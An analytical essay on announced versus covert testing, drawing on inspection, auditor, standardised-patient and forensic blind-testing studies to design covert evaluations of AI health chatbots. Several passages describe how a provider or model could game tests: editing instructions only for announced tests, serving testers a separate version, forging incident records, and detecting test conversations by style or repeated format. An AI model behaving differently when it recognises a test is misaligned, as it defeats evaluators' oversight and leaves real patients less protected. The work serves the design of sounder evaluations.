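The Finnish inspections were not randomly assigned to be announced or unannounced. Inspectors may have preferred to arrive unannounced at plants they distrusted, in which case some of the gap reflects differences between the plants rather than the effect of notice. The researchers reduced this problem by including only plants that had received one of the two best grades at the previous inspection. They could not test the differences statistically because many plants appeared in the data several times.

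### What can change before the inspector arrives

These results are easier to reconcile if notice distorts an inspection only when the inspected party gains by looking better than it is and can change what the inspector will see in the time available. In the Danish trial, the inspected parties had little to gain by looking better than they were. In the Finnish plants, a serious fault led to a follow-up inspection, and the gaps were mostly widest where problems could be fixed quickly.

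The right amount of notice depends on what is being inspected. Kosola and colleagues cite a study of food-service businesses in which a day's warning affected the grades, but an hour's warning left too little time to correct faults. Accreditors often tell hospitals the date of a visit six to twelve months ahead, partly to give them a deadline for making improvements. If a hospital spends those months training its staff to identify patients correctly, its patients will probably still benefit after the visit.

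An AI provider can change its software, and change it back, much faster than a hospital can change how it operates. It can also run a separate version for testers, which a hospital can't do. If the provider of the health chatbot learns an hour ahead that a triage test is coming, it can add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to recommend an ambulance whenever a user mentions chest discomfort. If this annoys too many ordinary users, the provider can delete the line after the test, or apply it only to accounts that look like the regulator's.

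Other parts of an AI company are slower to change. Training a new model takes much longer than editing an instruction, and a company can't quickly hire an experienced safety team or accumulate a year of genuine incident records (though it could forge them). Surprise should therefore matter more when an evaluator tests how a chatbot behaves than when it reviews how the company is run. The Dutch and Australian studies are consistent with this, since short or no notice was most useful for judging the care itself. Notice has a practical advantage for reviewing an organisation, because people need time to gather documents and make the right staff available.

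Keeping the date secret also doesn't help once the inspectors have arrived. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* uses records from 1,984 American hospitals to compare patients admitted during a surprise survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Mortality was slightly but significantly lower in the survey weeks, possibly because staff take more care while surveyors are in the building.

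The first suspicious conversation alerts the chatbot's provider to a test, just as the arrival of surveyors alerts staff to an inspection. The evaluator therefore has to keep the test hidden while it is running, as covert patients do in clinics.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can also distort the result, even if it keeps the inspection date secret. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

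Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, as J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes. At random, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one, which worked as follows:

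- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. These back-checks covered a fifth of the audits.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

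Back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors, so the researchers could measure the auditors' honesty directly by comparing the two sets of readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The reform also led plants to reduce their pollution.

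The old reports resemble the loan audit in the previous section, where a bank needed to alter only two answers to pass. An auditor who wants to please a client only needs to report a reading just under the limit. Regulators can therefore look for an unusual cluster of results just inside a threshold as a warning sign, even without knowing the true values.

Even if only a fifth of audits are back-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

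The experiment does not show which part of the reform was responsible, because the plants in the new system received all of it as a package. The parts probably depend on each other. A flat fee removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but it also lets the auditor collect the fee without measuring anything. Back-checks discourage this, but alone they might catch some false reports and still leave auditors dependent on their clients for the next contract. The accuracy bonus came only in the second year, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of experience with the new system.

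A similar arrangement for AI would require an independent body to pick the evaluator and pay it from a common fund, perhaps financed by a levy on providers. A second evaluator would then repeat a random fifth of the cases. But a provider could update its chatbot between the test and the back-check, and the two evaluators would get different answers even if both were honest. The second evaluator would therefore need to test the same version, ideally on the same day. If the first evaluator has kept complete transcripts of the conversations it reported, the second can check the scoring at any time, but it can't tell from them whether the first left out inconvenient conversations.

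Control over publication also matters, though the Gujarat experiment did not test it separately. Raji and colleagues argue that a company can manipulate even an outside consultant's work if it manages the release of the findings. They cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a company that sells automated hiring tools. They also mention Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that advertised 100% accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method while facing legal action over how it collected its data. A central fund would not stop a provider from presenting a narrow result as a general endorsement.

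### Does inspection itself change behaviour?

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) examined whether inspections improve anything beyond the inspector's report. They compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen.

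Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages or sales. They compared inspection with no inspection, so they did not test whether surprise matters. Their results, measured in injuries and costs rather than inspectors' grades, show that inspections can make workplaces safer.

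An equivalent study of AI would track harm to ordinary users, for example the number of people who delayed going to hospital on a chatbot's advice. These figures would be hard to collect, but they would help distinguish a provider that repaired its system from one that only learned to pass the test. A provider can respond to a covert test only if it learns the result, or if it already expects such tests and wants to be ready for them.

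### Could anyone run such an experiment on AI providers?

Randomisation makes two groups comparable on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment or to chance. With hundreds of plants or workplaces, chance is easy to assess, but far fewer companies build frontier models. If a regulator randomly put three of six providers under a Gujarat-style system, and all three then did better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty. With two of four providers, it would do so one time in six.

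The regulator could instead randomise within each provider by tossing a coin before each test to decide whether to announce it. If the chatbot consistently did better on announced tests of equal difficulty, the provider or someone on its staff would probably be using the notice to prepare. This method would be good at detecting changes that disappear after the test. It would miss permanent repairs, because a fault fixed before an announced test in March would still be fixed for an unannounced one in April.

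A provider that knew about the experiment could also manipulate it. It could choose not to prepare for the announced tests, so that surprise seemed unnecessary, and then use the notice to prepare once the regulator had abandoned surprise tests. Danish hospital managers may have ignored their notice without intending to manipulate the results, but this would have affected the data in the same way.

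The experiment would also need realistic stakes, since one without consequences would repeat the main weakness of the Danish trial. Higher stakes might weaken the protections that worked in Gujarat. Random assignment stops a provider from rewarding a friendly evaluator with the next contract, but a wealthy provider could still offer the evaluator's staff well-paid jobs. And if only two or three organisations were able to test frontier models, each provider would soon know them all, even with random assignment.

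None of these experiments tested something that can itself react to being tested, as a frontier model may. A factory chimney in Surat can't detect an auditor measuring its smoke, so honest auditors and effective back-checks were enough to get accurate readings.

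## Covert simulated cases in clinics and laboratories

Doctors and laboratory analysts can work more carefully when they notice a test. Health researchers and crime laboratories therefore disguise test cases, and some have measured how often the cases are detected. The most developed method is the unannounced standardised patient, a trained actor who visits a clinic posing as a real patient.

### How researchers build a covert patient

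Researchers first need a condition that an actor can portray by talking and for which experts agree on the right response. Tuberculosis works because a patient in the early stages may show little beyond a persistent cough and a fever. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2018), in *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, sent actors to private practitioners in Mumbai and Patna. Beforehand, a panel of clinicians, economists, anthropologists and guideline experts agreed on four cases and the right response to each. In the simplest case, the patient has had a cough and fever for two to three weeks. The practitioner passes by ordering a chest X-ray or a test of sputum (coughed-up mucus), or referring the patient elsewhere. This standard was low, since practitioners who also gave out useless or harmful medicines still passed.

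*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) pools studies from four countries in which actors pose as patients. The actor opens with a scripted line about a cough that isn't getting better, and mentions night sweats or weight loss only if the doctor asks. The scripts also specify the patient's family situation, finances, smoking and drinking, so the actor rarely has to improvise.

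The actors are healthy local people who train for several weeks to play the role, remember everything the doctor does, and avoid injections and blood tests. In the South African study *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, they also had to pass for typical patients of each practice, so the researchers hired fluent speakers of isiZulu or isiXhosa who appeared to have low or middle incomes.

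Asking doctors for consent can put them on their guard. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, therefore asked village and township doctors to consent to a visit at some point in the next six months. The actors came about five weeks after the doctors agreed. In Mumbai and Patna, two ethics committees waived consent because they accepted that the risk to doctors and actors was minimal, and that doctors who had been asked might give the study away at association meetings. The Chinese arrangement is similar to the chatbot regulator's rules, which disclose that a test will come but not when.

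The actor arrives as an ordinary patient and pays the usual fee. Kwan and colleagues spaced the visits so that no practitioner saw more than two actors within five days. They also sent the simplest case first, because a patient with obvious tuberculosis might have made the practitioner more alert when the next patient came in with a cough. In Chinese villages, each clinic received only one actor because a second stranger would have stood out.

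After the visit, a supervisor takes the actor through a detailed questionnaire. In India, this happened within an hour or two. Sylvia and colleagues checked the answers against a hidden recording. In India, two doctors independently classified the medicines, and two pharmacists identified the loose, unlabelled pills that practitioners in Mumbai often dispensed. Finally, researchers ask the doctors whom the actors visited whether they noticed anything.

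### What the doctors did

Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardized patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, first tried the method for tuberculosis in Delhi, where 17 actors made 250 visits to 100 consenting practitioners. In Mumbai and Patna, 24 actors made the 2,602 visits in the main analysis, and practitioners handled 37% of them correctly. Practitioners with at least a standard medical degree handled 54% correctly, compared with 19% for the rest, who included practitioners of alternative medicine and people with no qualifications.

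In rural China, doctors handled 41% of 274 visits correctly. The rate was 90% in county hospitals, 38% in township health centres and 28% in village clinics. Doctors also prescribed antibiotics that do not treat tuberculosis in 61% of the visits.

Doctors can defend some of these failures, because most people with a cough don't have tuberculosis and a doctor might reasonably treat the symptoms and wait. But practitioners following that policy should have given roughly the same treatment, and those in Mumbai and Patna did not. In the 834 visits where they mishandled the simplest case, they gave only an ordinary antibiotic in 22%; an ordinary antibiotic with a stronger antibiotic, a steroid or cough syrup in 35%; some of those other medicines without the ordinary antibiotic in 22%; and something else or nothing in 21%.

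### The same doctors with a declared case

Weeks after the covert visits, Sylvia and colleagues gave the same case to 243 of the village and township doctors, this time telling them it was an exercise. One interviewer played the patient and another took notes. Researchers call a declared case a vignette, whether it is acted or written. The doctors handled 81% of the vignettes correctly, whereas village and township doctors had handled only 36% of the covert cases correctly.

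Das and colleagues found an even larger gap in Delhi. Only seven doctors (10%) ordered an X-ray or sputum test for the covert patient, according to the abstract archived by TB Online. Daniels and colleagues report that the rate was 62 percentage points higher on the vignette. Sylvia and colleagues report that, by 2017, every study comparing vignettes with covert patients had found this "know-do gap" between what doctors know and what they do.

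Doctors also do things in practice that they don't do in a declared test. The Chinese doctors prescribed antibiotics 24 percentage points less often in the vignettes than to the covert patients. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019), a guide to the method, suggests money as a likely reason. It describes an experiment by Janet Currie and colleagues in China, in which actors posed as patients seeking treatment for a viral sore throat, for which antibiotics were not appropriate. When the actor said he would buy his medicines elsewhere, so the doctor could not profit from the sale, the share of visits ending in an antibiotic prescription fell from 85% to 14%.

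The know-do gap is the strongest evidence that a test people recognise doesn't measure how they ordinarily work. The doctors, the illness and the script were the same in the vignettes and the covert visits. When a doctor orders an X-ray in the vignette but sends the covert patient home with pills, ignorance can't explain the difference.

However, the 45-point gap combines the effect of knowing about the test with the effect of facing no consequences. In the vignette, the interviewers told doctors that the patient would follow any instruction, and ordering an X-ray cost doctors no income and required no working machine. Many of the real clinics had no machine. Township centres with both an X-ray machine and someone to operate it handled 46% of covert patients correctly, compared with 28% elsewhere. Still, a doctor without a machine could have passed by referring the patient. To separate the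 two effects, a researcher would need people to do the same real work on declared and covert cases, as laboratory analysts can.

### False evidence in a crime laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples whose correct results the test's organiser knows. Most of these tests are declared. The samples arrive in unfamiliar packaging with unfamiliar paperwork, and critics cited in *Blind testing in firearms* consider them too easy. (A declared sample also creates a temptation to get help, and in the US a clinical laboratory can lose its certificate for sending one to another laboratory.)

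The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began adding covert samples to its normal work in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how its quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, prepares them:

- A website generates a name and date of birth for the suspect, an online map supplies a Houston address, and the police records system issues a genuine case number.
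- For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and pack the tubes in an ordinary police kit.
- For fingerprints, staff volunteers have registered their own prints under false names in the local database.
- Police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division then tells each officer about the case, in case an analyst calls with a question.

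By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all of them satisfactorily by the laboratory's criteria. They had spotted 51.

The perfect score is limited evidence because the laboratory's own staff ran the programme, and managers in the firearms section both prepared the evidence and judged the results. Work could also be rated "satisfactory" despite mistakes. In one case an analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and in another a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination. The laboratory changed its procedures after each mistake but did not count either as a failure.

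The total also obscures how little testing some sections received. It includes 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work but could not see the colleague's conclusion. Excluding those and the 51 cases that analysts recognized as tests leaves 810. If these resembled a random sample of real work, zero failures would rule out a failure rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. For ordinary firearms cases, of which only 22 went unnoticed, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 13%.

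The Houston programme also did not directly compare covert samples with declared ones. For that comparison, Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both kinds. Analysts made more errors on the covert samples, both false negatives and false positives. This supports the clinical evidence because the analysts had to do real work on both kinds of sample. But the study is nearly half a century old, and the gap could partly reflect a difference in difficulty, since the covert samples were made to look like routine submissions.

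### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security has automated covert simulated cases. In threat image projection, software in an X-ray scanner adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. If the threat was fictional, the screen shows this and the bag can continue. If they miss a fictional threat, a message appears. Over time, the operator builds a detection rate for each screener.

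The simulated threats are easy to disguise because everything in the image except the weapon is real. Screeners know that fictional threats appear but not in which bags. The main weakness is that pictures in the library can become familiar. A screener who has seen the same picture of a pistol many times may spot it from memory, which doesn't show that they could find a different pistol. Projection also tests only how screeners read images. Testing whether a colleague then searches the bag properly requires someone to carry a dummy weapon through the checkpoint.

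These tests change the work they measure. People searching images tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and most screeners will never see a real bomb. Fictional threats make targets more common, which probably keeps screeners more alert. The resulting detection rate describes screening with the software switched on and may not hold if the airport switches it off. This doesn't matter if the software always runs, because every shift then has the same conditions. Houston similarly aims to run covert cases all year, equal to 5% of its normal workload. By contrast, the chatbot regulator tests for only 72 hours, so it has to assume that the provider behaves the same way during the rest of the half-year.

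### Measuring how often the disguise fails

In the previous sections, the evaluator could not work out q, the share of cases that a system fails to recognise, from the test results. When the test-takers are human, researchers can estimate q by asking them afterwards.

Sylvia and colleagues asked the 243 village and township doctors whether they had suspected any patient of being an actor. Nine said yes, and six gave descriptions that matched the actor. No doctor had voiced suspicion during a visit, so counting only open challenges would have given a detection rate of zero. Some doctors may have become suspicious only when the patient failed to return with test results, too late to affect the treatment. Even if all six had recognised the actor at once and passed only for that reason, the measured success rate would have been about 2.5 points too high, far too little to account for a 45-point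 gap. In Delhi, the detection rate was 4.7%, according to Grand Challenges Canada, one of the study's funders.

In Houston, an analyst who correctly identifies a covert case wins a coffee-shop gift card, and one who wrongly accuses a real case pays a dollar. Detection varied widely between types of evidence:

| Type of evidence | Covert cases completed | Spotted | Share spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
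| Blood alcohol | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Analysts who claim the card must explain why they suspected the case, and the quality division uses their reasons to make later simulated cases harder to spot. The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Pure drugs from a vendor didn't look like Houston street drugs, so the police supplied some they had been about to destroy. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would put their hands. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical chemical readings.

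Almost all of these clues came from paperwork, packaging and coincidences between cases, rather than from the difficulty of the analysis. A person designing a test could easily overlook them while concentrating on its scientific content. Someone testing an AI system can make equivalent mistakes, such as opening ten accounts on the same afternoon or giving every invented patient perfect spelling.

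Interpreting a detection rate also requires knowing how often analysts raise false alarms. One firearms examiner correctly identified a covert case because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. If she often flagged cases for reasons like this, her correct guess would be little evidence that the case was poorly disguised. With covert cases at 5% of the work, flagging cases at random would make money only if the gift card were worth more than $19. But the reward did make analysts much more alert to possible tests, so the laboratory may have measured a higher detection rate than it would have without the reward.

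### What repeating the same case adds

Hospital records can't easily show which doctors are better, because doctors see different patients and the diagnosis in the record may be wrong. Sending every doctor the same simulated patient, with a known condition, solves both problems. Kwan and colleagues used this method to compare Patna, in one of India's poorest states, with the much richer Mumbai, and found no significant difference in how often fully qualified doctors handled the cases correctly.

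Covert simulated cases depend on the evaluator knowing the correct answer. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality division had contaminated the sample.

Researchers can also change one detail of a case to see what drives behaviour, as Currie and colleagues did with the sale of medicines. The number of actors then matters as well as the number of visits. In Mumbai, practitioners in one programme were supposed to give eligible patients vouchers for free tests. When actors said they had heard the tests were free, the share who received an X-ray voucher rose from 20.3% to 28.6%. Kwan and colleagues report in their guide that this difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the small number of actors, some of whom may have been more persuasive than others. Hundreds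 of chatbot conversations have a similar weakness if they all use one author's scripts.

One covert visit is weak grounds for disqualifying a doctor, even when thousands of visits give an accurate picture of a city. In Patna, 109 visits repeated the simplest case with a different actor, and practitioners behaved the same way about 75% of the time. This suggests a fairly stable habit for common actions, but chance can produce nearly as much agreement for rare ones. If every practitioner took a particular action at random in 15% of visits, two visits would still agree about 75% of the time.

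A case is also easier to prepare for if everyone is sent the same one. The guide describes a training programme for informal practitioners in India in which the trainers did not know which illnesses the actors would present, so they could not tailor their teaching to those illnesses. The training improved correct management but did not reduce the use of unnecessary medicines.

### What an actor cannot show

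An actor can describe symptoms but can't produce a broken leg, a pregnancy or a shadow on the lung. It would also be unethical to simulate conditions that might lead to surgery or a hospital stay. The tuberculosis test therefore had to end once the doctor ordered an X-ray, which made it too lenient on the Chinese county hospitals. Of their 21 doctors, 19 ordered an X-ray, but they may have ordered one for every patient with a cough. Sylvia and colleagues later showed county doctors X-rays from real tuberculosis patients who matched the script. Only 32% of those who had ordered an X-ray for the actor mentioned tuberculosis as a possible diagnosis.

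Houston's covert cases also have to stop before an analyst searches the national database. The DNA in them comes from staff volunteers or an outside vendor, and the laboratory keeps these known profiles out of the database, so the programme can't test that step.

Researchers have validated the method only for single visits. In China, 11% of doctors asked the patient to come back, but the actors did not return because a second visit would have increased the risk of detection. The results therefore provide little evidence about how doctors manage chronic illness or treat patients they have known for years.

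Some of these limits disappear when the test-taker is a chatbot that can't physically examine patients. A typed script can portray a pregnancy as easily as a cough, and *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots with scripted patients. But typed scripts share a problem with actors, who are unusually good patients. Actors remember when the cough started and answer the question the doctor asked, while real patients are often confused about their symptoms and can mislead the doctor.

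## Covert and simulated-user tests of AI products

Several research groups have tested publicly available health chatbots with scripted patients. The researchers open the chatbot as a customer would and describe an invented illness. Most of these tests are only loosely covert, since the researchers often make no attempt to hide that the patient is invented, whereas an actor in a Mumbai clinic works hard to pass for a real one.

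### 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot

*Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested the free public version of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024. The paper's description of the method mentions no arrangement with Baidu, so the company presumably did not know about the test.

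The researchers trained two simulated patients, one with asthma and one with unstable angina (chest pain that can precede a heart attack). In each conversation, the patient opened with a complaint such as recent chest pain, answered ERNIE Bot's questions from a fixed script, and then asked for a diagnosis. The researchers varied six facts about the patient: sex, age, household wealth, insurance, place of residence, and official registration as urban or non-urban. They ran each of the 64 combinations three times for each illness, for a total of 384 conversations. Each conversation started in a new chat with the memory cleared.

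The researchers scored the replies against Chinese clinical guidelines. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the reply contained at least one expected diagnosis, and a prescription as correct if it contained at least one recommended medicine. In February 2025 they ran smaller tests of the same kind on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and primary-care doctors in the city of Luohe. The doctors had agreed to the visits but did not know which illnesses to expect.

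| | ERNIE Bot (384 trials) | Doctors (40) | ChatGPT-4o (40) | DeepSeek R1 (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct medicine | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Any unnecessary test | 91.9% | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Any inappropriate medicine | 57.8% | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Medicines per consultation | 4.1 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The scoring rule favours long lists. A chatbot that names four medicines has four chances to include the right one, while the doctors prescribed less than one on average. When Si and colleagues counted only ERNIE Bot's first answer, correct diagnoses fell to 55.5% and correct medicines to 86.2%. This removed more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses, though they call the drop slight. ERNIE Bot still did much better than the doctors.

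It also covered only 5.1% of the essential questions and tests for asthma, yet it named the right illness in 78% of those conversations. It was probably inferring asthma from the opening complaint, which works in typical cases but could go badly wrong when breathlessness has another cause.

ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 medicines to patients who said they were well off and 3.73 to those who said they were poor. It also ordered slightly more tests for the wealthier patients (3.26 against 2.93), and it diagnosed 65-year-olds correctly more often than 55-year-olds (82.3% against 72.4%). The researchers made 48 comparisons (eight scores across six traits), so chance alone would produce two or three results below the usual 5% significance threshold. The difference in medicines remains significant after correcting for this, but the differences in tests and in diagnosis by age do not.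 The wealthier patients did not benefit from the additional medicines if those medicines were unnecessary.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool inside ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Over three days, five team members typed prompts into the ordinary web interface, each from a separate machine. The paper's supplement describes the platform in detail and mentions no involvement by OpenAI.

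They wrote thirty medical scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as laboratory results and one without. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included an "anchoring" statement that might sway the judgment of urgency. This produced 960 prompts. Every prompt required a short explanation, a confidence percentage and one of four letters:

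- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt also told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors had already agreed on the right letter, or two acceptable neighbouring letters, for each scenario, so scoring only required comparing ChatGPT Health's letter with theirs.

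ChatGPT Health chose too low a letter in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%). All 64 concerned just two illnesses. It chose too low a letter in 28 of 32 replies about worsening asthma and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

A reviewer had questioned the small number of emergencies, so the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 of those cases. The failure rate across all six illnesses was 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often the product fails in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of illnesses. According to the journal's peer review file, the same reviewer warned against treating the 960 prompts as 960 separate tests, since changing the patient's race or sex hardly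 affected the replies.

Testing the public product revealed a problem that a test of the underlying model would have missed. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis-line number when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 relevant replies. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared all sixteen times when the message contained only symptoms and never when the message also included laboratory results. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, as calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Because 39 of the 41 banners came from just two of the seven scenarios, the results are weak evidence of any relationship with risk, though they are good evidence that the alerts were erratic.

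### Does a single prompt misrepresent the product?

OpenAI objected that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, Medical Economics reports. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios".

The objection has some force because the prompt told the chatbot not to do what a good triage nurse does. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much this matters. The researchers could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave sixty of the original prompts to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. They kept the medical facts the same but changed the wording of the question and the form of the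 answer. Two language models converted free-text answers into letters.

| Wording | Answer | Correct, all sixty cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last column covers only the four asthma and ketoacidosis prompts behind the 52%. Free text produced the largest number of apparent failures, and each was a C instead of a D. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scoring models recorded the main recommendation but not the conditional one. Of all the free-text answers, 60%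 gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported.

In a separate experiment with another asthma case, requiring models to answer with a letter had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 letter answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to none, and two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. A test that uses only one format can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would in another.

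These results cast doubt on the 52% as a failure rate for the product, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health does better in conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other configurations, and also stopped after one reply. OpenAI's statements to the two outlets included no results from longer conversations. A chatbot that asks good questions might recognize the danger on the second turn, but some patients will stop reading once it tells them they can wait a day or two.

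Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their figure is probably a lower bound on the problem, because real patients give less complete and less organised information than their prompts did. But their own results give a reason to doubt this. ChatGPT Health rated ketoacidosis too low in 5 of 16 replies when the prompts included laboratory results, and in none when they didn't. The additional measurements seem to have led it to give lower ratings, and several of its explanations mention stable readings.

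The right answer for the asthma case is also in dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues base their answer, D, on guidelines, and their version of the case with measurements includes signs of impending respiratory failure. The doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that D was the only defensible answer. That was one doctor and a small sample, but the dispute matters because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures.

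OpenAI is right that the study doesn't measure ordinary use, but it still gives good reason to worry about how ChatGPT Health handled worsening asthma in January 2026. A better test would script the patient's answers and let the chatbot ask questions before anyone scores its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field. Si and colleagues had already used this kind of script with ERNIE Bot, but to test diagnosis and prescribing rather than triage.

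### Do simulated patients resemble real ones?

A fixed script can't cover every question, so researchers increasingly let a language model play the patient. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator therefore has separate settings for the medical facts and for the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style.

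Fifteen people then tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also created five kinds of simulated patient and used them to test how well four language models judged urgency across 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. The patient's communication style could significantly change the result. A regulator that simulates only calm, articulate patients may therefore approve a chatbot that fails people who ramble or panic.

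In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) created 44 virtual patients from dialogues in which doctors had played the patient. People who tried to identify the virtual patients' replies did worse than chance, usually mistaking them for real ones. But a person who answered "real" every time would get the same result. To rule that out, a researcher also needs to know how often the judges recognised real patients correctly.

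Simulated patients can be convincing in individual conversations but unrealistic as a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients given only an overall severity with others given the symptom profile of a real person. After the interviews, human raters placed 35% of the first group at the intended severity and 60% above it, compared with 56% and 26% of the second group. A language model told to play a moderately ill patient apparently tends to exaggerate the illness.

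Exaggeration can also make a test too easy. The patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the symptoms checked, so an assessor that reported every symptom in every patient would score 81%. The AI assessor in the study scored 96% to 98%. If every simulated patient had every symptom, an assessor that always reported every symptom would score 100%, and the test could not distinguish it from a good one.

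### Why fooling people is not enough

The 55% accuracy is for fifteen people trying to spot simulated conversations, and the chatbot under test may be better or worse at it.

Software can detect patterns that human readers overlook. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a classifier identified, with about 98% accuracy, which language model had written a text. The classifier was trained on examples from each model and relied on small regularities of style. If a language model plays the patient, its messages may contain similar regularities. A chatbot might recognise them, especially if its training data included similar simulated conversations.

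The chatbot may also have information the judges lacked, such as account details or earlier messages, while a human judge might notice an implausible family story that the chatbot would miss. Human accuracy therefore can't be used to estimate q, the share of cases the system fails to recognise. Estimating q requires experiments on the models themselves.

The provider can do better still because it can compare conversations. Suppose it suspects that 61 conversations come from one source, and it can judge with 55% accuracy whether each is from a tester. If its errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about the source about 78% of the time. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, but a provider could also find much better clues than a human reader can. For example, all 960 prompts to ChatGPT Health demanded the same three-part answer, so a simple text search would have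 found them.

### Does the tester get what users get?

A realistic simulated patient is of little use if the tester gets a different product from other users. In the Mumbai study, the same doctors saw both actors and real patients, but a chatbot can run on different systems for different accounts.

Some of the reasons are innocent. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may send requests to another version of a model when the usual one is busy. It can also update a model without telling anyone. Si and colleagues collected their ERNIE Bot conversations over about five months, so their 77.3% could be an average over several versions. ChatGPT Health users can connect their medical records and fitness app data. A new account has no history, so the replies it gets may not resemble those that a diabetic user with three years of connected records receives.

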